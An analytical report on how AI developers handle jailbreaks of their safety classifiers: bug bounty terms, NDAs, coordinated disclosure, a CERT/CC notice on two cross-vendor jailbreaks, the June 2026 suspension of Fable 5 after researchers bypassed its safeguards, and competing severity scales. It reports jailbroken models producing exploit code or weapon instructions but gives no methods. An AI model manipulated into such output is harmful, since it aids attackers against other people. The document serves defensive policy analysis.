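None of these documents includes enough detail to reproduce the errors. Withholding that detail is right for misses but harder to justify for false alarms, since a list of 100 harmless questions that a classifier blocked last month would give an attacker very little and would let users judge the problem for themselves.

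Anthropic describes its rules better than OpenAI does, but OpenAI provides better measurements of how often its classifiers miss harmful content. Recall of 80.6% means little to a reader who does not know what OpenAI counts as harmful, and a careful list of prohibited activities does not show how often the classifier follows it. OpenAI's published misses do not show that its classifiers are worse than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's announcements give no way to tell whether its miss rate is higher or lower.

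OpenAI's reason for secrecy is also too general to explain every omission. It plausibly explains withholding the details of a jailbreak, but not the precision of GPT-5.6's monitor, which would mostly have helped customers estimate how often to expect a wrongful block.

### Gaps found after release

Developers have more control over how they report gaps they find before launch. OpenAI fixed the jailbreak that had worked on 10% of tasks before publishing the GPT-5.6 card, so it could present the problem and the solution together. When someone finds a gap in a model already in public use, the developer may have to explain it while still working on the fix.

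The best-documented case is the way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers found in June. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. It said that in the few cases the new classifier does not block, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

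Anthropic gave a measured rate for a specific gap, which is more than it has published about any other miss in Fable 5. It did not publish the technique or the number of attempts behind the 99%. Like OpenAI's 0%, the 99% applies to one technique, and a small variation might succeed more often. Anthropic had little choice about discussing this gap, because the government's response had already cut off all the model's users. The post is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would describe a less conspicuous gap in the same detail.

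OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a change log, which makes it possible to check what the company added later. OpenAI listed six changes between 9 and 29 September:

- two revisions to its account of how well the model follows its instructions and how it reasons about being tested,
- a correction to health scores that a faulty setup had distorted,
- a note that it had updated some of its tests,
- two appendices on new products.

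None of the six is about the classifiers that guard against misuse. OpenAI may have found no gap worth reporting in that time, or it may have fixed some without mentioning them in the card. Readers can't tell which from the change log, because OpenAI has not said it will record such fixes there.

The corrections are still valuable. OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests of Astra's behaviour does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on launch day, describes the same tests as evidence that Astra is better aligned but does not include the later warning.

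Anthropic also keeps a change log for its Fable 5 card, but amending a card can remove information. An amendment in June removed the estimate of how much traffic the hidden safeguard affected. OpenAI also removed a chart from the Astra card, though it disclosed the removal and explained that the chart had caused confusion. Developers could avoid losing information by keeping old versions available beside the new one.

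Developers could also record repaired gaps in the same log. An entry would need only the field, the dates when the developer learned of the gap and fixed it, and the success rate before and after the fix. OpenAI published most of this for the jailbreak it fixed before GPT-5.6's launch, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

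## How outside researchers report a gap and when they may publish it

Developers sometimes learn about a gap from outsiders, as Anthropic did when Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An outside researcher first has to find a channel that accepts the report. The developer then reproduces the jailbreak, grades it, repairs the classifier and tests the repair. Finally, they have to settle whether the researcher may publish. A report can stall at any of these steps.

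### Finding a channel

Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws. Some pay for reports through bug bounties, and others offer only thanks and legal protection. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope in 90% of cases, but jailbreaks in only 27%.

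The table shows where a researcher could take a jailbreak in late 2026.

| Developer and programme | Jailbreaks covered | Open to | Top reward | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal ones | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal ones | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Subject to a confidentiality agreement |
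| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Those that work on Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google, AI products | None, but users can send product feedback | – | – | – |
| Meta, all products | Not mentioned | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | None, but there is an email address for model issues | – | – | – |

Both biology bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the classifiers. In return, they get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model, with its live classifiers, for authorised attacks.

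In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants still sign an NDA. The earlier one covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional security findings and a base reward of up to $30,000 for other critical flaws in its core products. A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns more than most critical flaws in conventional security but much less than exceptional ones.

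Anthropic opened its cyber programme in July, after the Fable 5 suspension, and takes reports through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as unusually open in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Researchers sign no NDA, may publish once they have coordinated the timing, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity than biology because of government pressure. The type of harm may also matter, since software owners can repair the flaws that a cyber jailbreak helps attackers find, but nobody can quickly protect a population from a new pathogen.

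### Why many programmes exclude jailbreaks

Google explained its exclusion in a 2024 post, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, with three reasons:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be impossible.

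The argument about sessions makes sense for rude or false answers but not for weapons, whose victims are other people. Duplicates are a real problem because two researchers may submit differently worded attacks that exploit the same weakness. Google can't promise to stop every jailbreak, but it could fix the ones people report.

Google said in 2024 that it was reconsidering the exclusion, but kept it in the AI bounty it launched in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still encourages people to report jailbreaks. Google wants them to use the feedback tools in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, with no way to describe a jailbreak method or track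 a report.

OpenAI once gave a similar reason for its own exclusion, writing in an older copy of its Bugcrowd rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI again excluded jailbreaks, though it may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if they have "discrete remediation steps".

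Anthropic's public security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them, and its Transparency Hub lists a different one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far, in Anthropic's case, when they claim that researchers outside the biology bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But Anthropic's promise to acknowledge security reports within three business days may not apply to reports sent to these addresses.

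The two also write that Meta explicitly excludes jailbreaks, but Meta's scope page doesn't mention them. Meta invites reports of privacy or security problems with its language models, such as ways to extract training data, so a jailbreak that only produces harmful text probably wouldn't qualify.

SpaceXAI asks people to email model issues to its safety team, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is a single case, but it shows why an email address is a poor substitute for a programme that tracks and answers reports.

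### Legal protection for researchers

Looking for jailbreaks usually violates a developer's usage policy, so a researcher may face a ban or legal action. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

These promises may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak. Anthropic's safe harbour applies to research that follows its security policy, but that policy doesn't cover jailbreaks. The safe harbour also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could presumably still close the researcher's account. Meta offers protection if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the researcher has complied with its terms "in all respects". People in the biology bounties are better protected because the developer has authorised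 their attacks in advance.

### Reproducing and grading the report

Researchers can waste a lot of work on a report that the developer then rejects as out of scope. To prevent this, 0din, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, recommends that researchers send a short summary first. It promises to tell them within three business days whether the flaw is in scope.

After accepting a report, the developer tries to reproduce the jailbreak. Google says that even a well-written report with a clear video is sometimes not enough to do this. Closely related models can respond differently, and the same model may give different answers to the same request. If an attempt fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

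If an attack works once in a hundred tries, staff who try it 20 times have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. They would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time, so staff who try a valid attack five times would see it succeed at least once 97% of the time. The same rule would be risky for weapons-related attacks, because an attacker may need only one success.

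Judging an attack also takes more than reproducing it. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report on Fable 5 with the government and other partners.

In the biology bounties, the developer also decides how serious a jailbreak is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had a fairly clear test for the full reward. One prompt had to produce successful answers to all five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic gives participants its questions but scores their answers with an internal rubric. A researcher who disagrees with the score may have no independent person to appeal to, and the NDA bars them from disputing it publicly.

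Developers have reasons to grade reports strictly, since a low grade saves them money and lets them keep saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Strict grading can also be correct, because researchers have a reason to make their discoveries sound important. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a public severity scale, but only for cyber jailbreaks.

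### Repairing a classifier and testing the repair

Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing the code, but to fix a classifier, a developer may have to add examples of the attack to the training data and retrain it. The retrained classifier may block the reported wording but miss similar wording, or it may block more harmless requests.

Testing the repaired classifier on the reported prompts proves little if it was trained on them. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, partly addresses this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which allows it to withhold some attack prompts from the developer and use them later to check whether the repair worked.

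Suppose a researcher has 20 working prompts, gives the developer 15 and keeps five. If the repaired classifier blocks all 15 but misses four of the other five, the weakness remains. If it blocks all five, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a classifier that still missed a third of such prompts would do the same about 13% of the time. Holding back more prompts would make the test more reliable but leave the developer with fewer examples for the repair.

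Anthropic sets no deadline for repairs in its biology bounty terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, in FAR.AI's experience, developers decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee they will act on a finding.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

In software security, researchers and companies often follow coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately and waits for an agreed period, called an embargo, before publishing it, so that the company can fix it first. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and researchers could still warn other affected companies during that time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such reports since 1988. It passes them to the affected companies, then publishes a notice.

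The embargo stops attackers from learning about the flaw before the company has had time to fix it, and its end date gives the company a reason to hurry. An NDA without an end date also keeps the flaw secret but gives the company no such reason to hurry.

Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". To earn a reward, researchers must give Google time to fix a flaw, but Google does not try to control what they disclose. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports to its main security bounty if they are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000. It will publish them no sooner than 30 days after the fix. These open terms will rarely apply to jailbreaks, because Google's bounties exclude them and the two developers that pay for biology jailbreaks restrict publication.

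Under its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and says it will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But it asks them to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing anything, and sets no deadline for giving that confirmation.

Coordinated disclosure suits classifiers because developers need time for repairs, a deadline discourages delay, and other companies may have the same weakness. But it is harder to say when a fix is complete than with ordinary software, because a retrained classifier may stop only 95% of the attacks that used to work. Users of an online model have nothing to install, so they gain less from the technical details than software owners do, although business customers who know about the gap might add their own protections. A report can also include instructions for a weapon, which remain dangerous even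 after the classifier can block them.

Transluce's policy addresses most of these differences. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks like security flaws and generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers, and it can withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially for models that people have already downloaded.

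For flaws such as flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, since there may be no specific fix and early publication could help people choose safer products. It says it may be unable to follow its disclosure policy if it signs an NDA in exchange for special access to a model.

### A public notice about two jailbreaks

CERT/CC has already used its process for jailbreaks. In April 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (notice VU#667211). One jailbreak worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven, with almost the same wording on each service. CERT/CC rated both low in severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for harmful purposes.

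The companies did not all have the same time to respond.

| Company | Days between notification and publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 50 | Yes |
| Meta | 38 | None |
| X | 17 | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is listed as affected, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies notified. DeepSeek is also listed as affected, but its status for one of the jailbreaks is "Not Affected". In its statement, DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, so the contradiction may come from a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

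CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but the notice shows only DeepSeek's statement. It doesn't name the companies that made changes or give model versions, success rates or results of tests after the changes. It also doesn't show whether the jailbreaks got past separate classifiers or only the models' own refusals.

The public still learned from the notice that competing products shared a weakness, which no company's system card would have shown. If the notice had given a repair date and a retest result for each company, the public would also have learned which companies had fixed the problem.

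### The case for confidentiality

A developer can defend a long silence partly because jailbreaks transfer between models, as these two did. Suppose five developers learn of the same jailbreak, and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within 60 days. The chance that all five finish in time is

0.8⁵ = 33%.

If the researcher publishes the method on day 60, at least one model will probably still be vulnerable.

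Some repairs also take a long time. Anthropic's July post mentions jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and have no quick fix. If researchers published one of these at a fixed deadline, before the repair was ready, attackers would have working instructions. Even after a repair, the published method could help an attacker find a variation that the retrained classifier misses.

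An NDA also lets a developer share material it would not make public. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty see the test questions and sometimes attack classifiers before launch. If they could publish the questions, future participants could prepare for them, and Anthropic would have to write new ones.

These are good reasons to keep the prompts, the dangerous answers and the test questions secret, but they do not justify stopping a researcher from writing, "I reported a universal biology jailbreak in March, and the company fixed it in May." That sentence would hardly help an attacker, but the public would learn that the safeguard had failed and how long the repair took. Developers can also publish results without giving away methods. After Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reported the four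 winning teams' results and their rewards, $55,000 in total.

Because jailbreaks transfer, researchers also have a reason to warn other developers. Under Anthropic's biology terms, a researcher needs the company's consent to do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position unclear under both companies' NDAs. If the other four developers in the example never hear about the jailbreak, they are much less likely to fix it within 60 days, or at all.

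### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes soon:

- limit NDAs to dangerous answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can always inform governments and other affected developers,
- publish the rubric for grading jailbreaks, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals,
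- run reporting programmes all year for both cyber and weapons jailbreaks,
- share jailbreak data and defences with each other.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that accepts reports, grades them by a common standard and tells every affected developer at once. It would set an embargo, pay researchers from a fund financed by developers, and publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long each developer took to fix them.

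Both authors know the problem from experience, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, searches for jailbreaks himself, and FAR.AI sells or provides the kind of testing a clearinghouse might need. Researchers like them would gain credit, pay and freedom to publish.

Their account of the NDAs matches the companies' own terms. They have weaker evidence for their suggestion that fear of lawsuits makes developers ignore reports. They cite legal scholars' warnings that records of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, and OpenAI's since-withdrawn support for a bill limiting developers' liability. Neither shows that a developer ignored a report for this reason.

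Limiting the NDAs would be the easiest change, since Anthropic already accepts similar terms for cyber jailbreaks. Year-round reporting exists in biology, but only for people the developers accept. The clearinghouse would be harder to set up, because developers would have to agree on grades that could embarrass them, and a single collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system in 2025, with standard report forms, safe harbours for researchers and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. Piao and colleagues describe similar demands in their review of earlier research.

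Parts of such a system now exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about risks. Anthropic says the Forum announced plans in 2026 to include a broader range of organisations. Sharing information could help a fix spread from one company to another, but outsiders can't tell how often the members use the arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want that information published.

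In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. A researcher could use it to reach several developers without joining each one's bounty program. FLARE-AI is still at an early stage and depends on developers' cooperation. That may be hard to get, since six of the seven companies listed in CERT/CC's 2025 notice had no statement in it.

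## Rating a gap's severity after the Fable 5 suspension

Researchers who report a jailbreak often disagree with the developer about how serious it is. In June 2026, a similar disagreement between Anthropic and the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Anthropic and the government had no common scale for rating the gap's severity. Anthropic drafted one within weeks, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, published a comparable one.

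### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| Within days | US officials learn that researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model; Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
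| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a retrained classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

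Some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone regained access to Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because the government could approve a known list of American organisations for Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

### What each side said

CNAS quotes Anthropic as first describing the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic called the bypass minor. It said the technique had reached only into the safety margin and unlocked only routine defensive work.

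The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. This describes the source but not how dangerous the jailbreak was. A credible partner can report a minor jailbreak, so the statement doesn't contradict Anthropic.

Amazon's view is the hardest to establish, because neither Anthropic nor CNAS quotes the company's researchers on how serious they thought the bypass was. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) named those researchers as the source on 13 June, citing the Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic later confirmed this. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon. If the others used different techniques, Anthropic's published results don't cover them.

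On 26 June, CNAS still called the gap's severity "contested". The government lifted the controls four days later, but that didn't settle how severe the gap had been. By then Anthropic had retrained the classifier and promised the government more access to future models and safeguards. Either could have persuaded officials to lift the controls even if they still thought the original gap was serious.

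In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor "at most", but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Its main reason was that weaker models could find the same flaws. That finding came from Anthropic's tests, so Techzine's agreement adds little independent evidence.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic made three claims that bear on the severity of the gap and the quality of the repair.

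| Anthropic's claim | What Anthropic left out | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can find the same software flaws | The flaws, the instructions given to each model and the success rates | People with Amazon's report |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | The technique and the number of attempts | Amazon, and officials who know the technique |
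| The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often | How much more often | Users who had saved requests from before the suspension |

Anthropic's claim that weaker models could identify the same flaws matters most, because it implies that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among those models. All three were available to outsiders, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

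But saying that a model "could" find a flaw leaves out how often it succeeds. A model that finds the flaw in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in 20 attempts. If Fable 5 finds the flaw every time, it is a much better tool for an attacker, even though both models "could" find it. The weaker models would also have had an easier task if Anthropic had pointed them to the right part of the code. Anthropic doesn't describe how it ran the comparison.

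A more serious limitation is that Anthropic compared the models on flaws that Amazon had already found. Their success on those flaws doesn't show what else the technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 failed to find them, that would be strong evidence that the bypass was minor. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it reports no test of this kind.

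Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Since this finding also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon got past, it does not show that the new classifier closed the gap. Some commentators have overstated this independent evidence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) claims that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not say that it did.

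After Fable 5's return, FAR.AI provided an independent estimate of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak, but it isn't a test of Amazon's technique.

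Ordinary users could best check the claim about false alarms. Someone who had saved a few hundred coding requests from 9–12 June could have sent them again in July and compared the number of blocks. Single complaints are less useful. The Resilient Cyber article describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and being handed over to Opus 4.8, but the old classifier might have triggered the same handover.

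### How the draft scale works

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. If so, developers need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, for a similar purpose. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work.

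| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

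Capability gain also depends on how reliable the results are. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only five are real, the attacker needs a hacking expert to pick them out, so the score is lower. Anthropic scores the skill needed to operate the jailbreak separately, under ease of weaponization. If only a specialist in language models can use a jailbreak, but its results would help the best hackers, it scores high for capability gain and low for ease.

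The developer adds the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point multiplies the risk. For example, if every point triples the risk, a jailbreak with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 is 81 (3⁴) times as serious as one with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, because its total is four points higher.

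If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, however easy it is to use.

Adding scores can still rank jailbreaks badly. In this invented example, each axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a critical flaw in software used worldwide, after weeks of expert work | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
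| Slightly speeds up many routine attacks, using a prompt posted online | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The posted prompt gets twice as many points, though most people would worry more about the critical flaw. Anthropic allows the developer to raise a level when the sum understates the danger, and it gives three examples of good reasons:

- the jailbreak has produced something severe by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software,
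- the developer has no quick way to fix it,
- it becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

The developer may not set a level lower than the one the sum produces. This makes it harder to play down an embarrassing jailbreak, and underrating a dangerous jailbreak usually does more harm than overrating a harmless one. But if the sum overrates the posted prompt, nobody can correct the result. Overrating also does harm if governments use the levels to decide when to restrict a model.

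Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Why the level falls in the Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how the date of an assessment affects the level. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can, the capability gain is high because the attacker learns about a serious flaw that they could not have found otherwise.

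If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 even if it works on the first try and everybody knows about it. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the rating is different because other tools can now find the flaw too.

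This does not break the rule against lowering a level, which limits the developer's discretion only within one assessment. A later assessment starts again with the tools available at that time, so a published level needs a date.

If weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do, the technique would also have scored CJS-0. In that case, the government shut down a widely used model over a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. If the technique could also have found flaws that other models could not, the score would have been higher, perhaps much higher. The scale alone would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have led both sides to test whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 did.

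### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November, the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four axes as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They are almost the same as Anthropic's, under slightly different names. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

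The Forum scores each axis from zero to three. For capability scope, a jailbreak gets three if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of discovery, it gets zero if the finder needs very expensive computing or privileged access. A jailbreak that government testers found with privileged access might therefore score low for ease of discovery, even if a criminal could find it another way.

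The Forum combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A ceiling could prevent the problem with the posted prompt in the invented example, because a jailbreak that gave attackers only a little help could not earn a high rating just for being easy and well known.

The Forum is taking comments on its version of the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime, so no developer should have adopted it yet. Anthropic's draft is closer to practical use. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, describes it as the framework for rating jailbreaks that researchers submit to Anthropic's cyber programme on HackerOne.

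### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its scale. Mozilla's 0DIN programme already had a scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* says JEF, like CVSS, should give researchers a common language for deciding what to fix first.

| What the rating considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | 0DIN |
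|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the results | Capability gain | Unlocks | Fidelity, the amount of prohibited content in the answer |
| Range of requests | Breadth across cyber tasks | Universality, within a field or across fields | Share of test subjects on which it works |
| Length of the task | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
| Range of models | Not scored | Not scored | Shares of vendors and models affected |
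| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | Not scored |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | No formula | 0 to 10 |

CNAS uses "depth" to mean whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model does on its own. This is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards 95% of the time at each step has only an 8% chance of surviving 50 steps, if the steps are independent. That would hardly affect an attacker who wants a single answer, but it might keep one who wants the model to break into a network from ever finishing. Anthropic's draft could account for depth under capability gain, though two people might then treat it differently.

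0DIN's formula is the easiest to apply consistently, because most of it consists of counting. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it as

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity),

where each term is a share between 0 and 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 6.95.

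A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject but affected only one model would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 6.65, slightly less than 0DIN's example. That ranking is useful to an organisation that collects jailbreaks for many companies' products and wants to know which affect the most models. It would be much less useful to a government if the one affected model could do far more damage than the other nine.

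0DIN also doesn't lower a score to account for what attackers can already do. A jailbreak that worked everywhere would score 10 even if all the answers were in a public library. The subjects differ from Anthropic's too. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations among the harms covered. A JEF score therefore can't be converted into a CJS level.

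None of these scales accounts for what a customer has connected to the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari, Microsoft also recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. A developer can't make this judgement for every customer, so customers would have to adjust the published level themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most would, because few organisations adjusted CVSS scores.

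### When developers grade themselves

Under Anthropic's draft, the developer of the affected model scores the jailbreak, even though the developer benefits from a low score. The disputes over severity that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe could therefore continue under the new scale.

The rule against lowering a level helps only after the developer has scored the four axes, so a developer that wants a low level can score them strictly from the start. Capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment, offers the most room for this because the score depends on which other tools the developer chooses for comparison and how hard it tries to make them succeed.

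A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability, so a confidentiality agreement can lower the severity level even if nobody fixes the classifier. The lower level fairly reflects the immediate danger, since fewer people know the method, but the gap in the classifier may still be large.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it rates also own it. It suggests moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in that choice. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so a move to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not end it.

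Having a neutral body such as OWASP own the rating rules wouldn't make individual ratings independent, because a developer could still apply them leniently to its own models. CNAS would go further by having CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test them on other companies' models and assess the severity. This would address the main weaknesses in the published evidence on Fable 5, which covers one technique and comes mostly from Anthropic.

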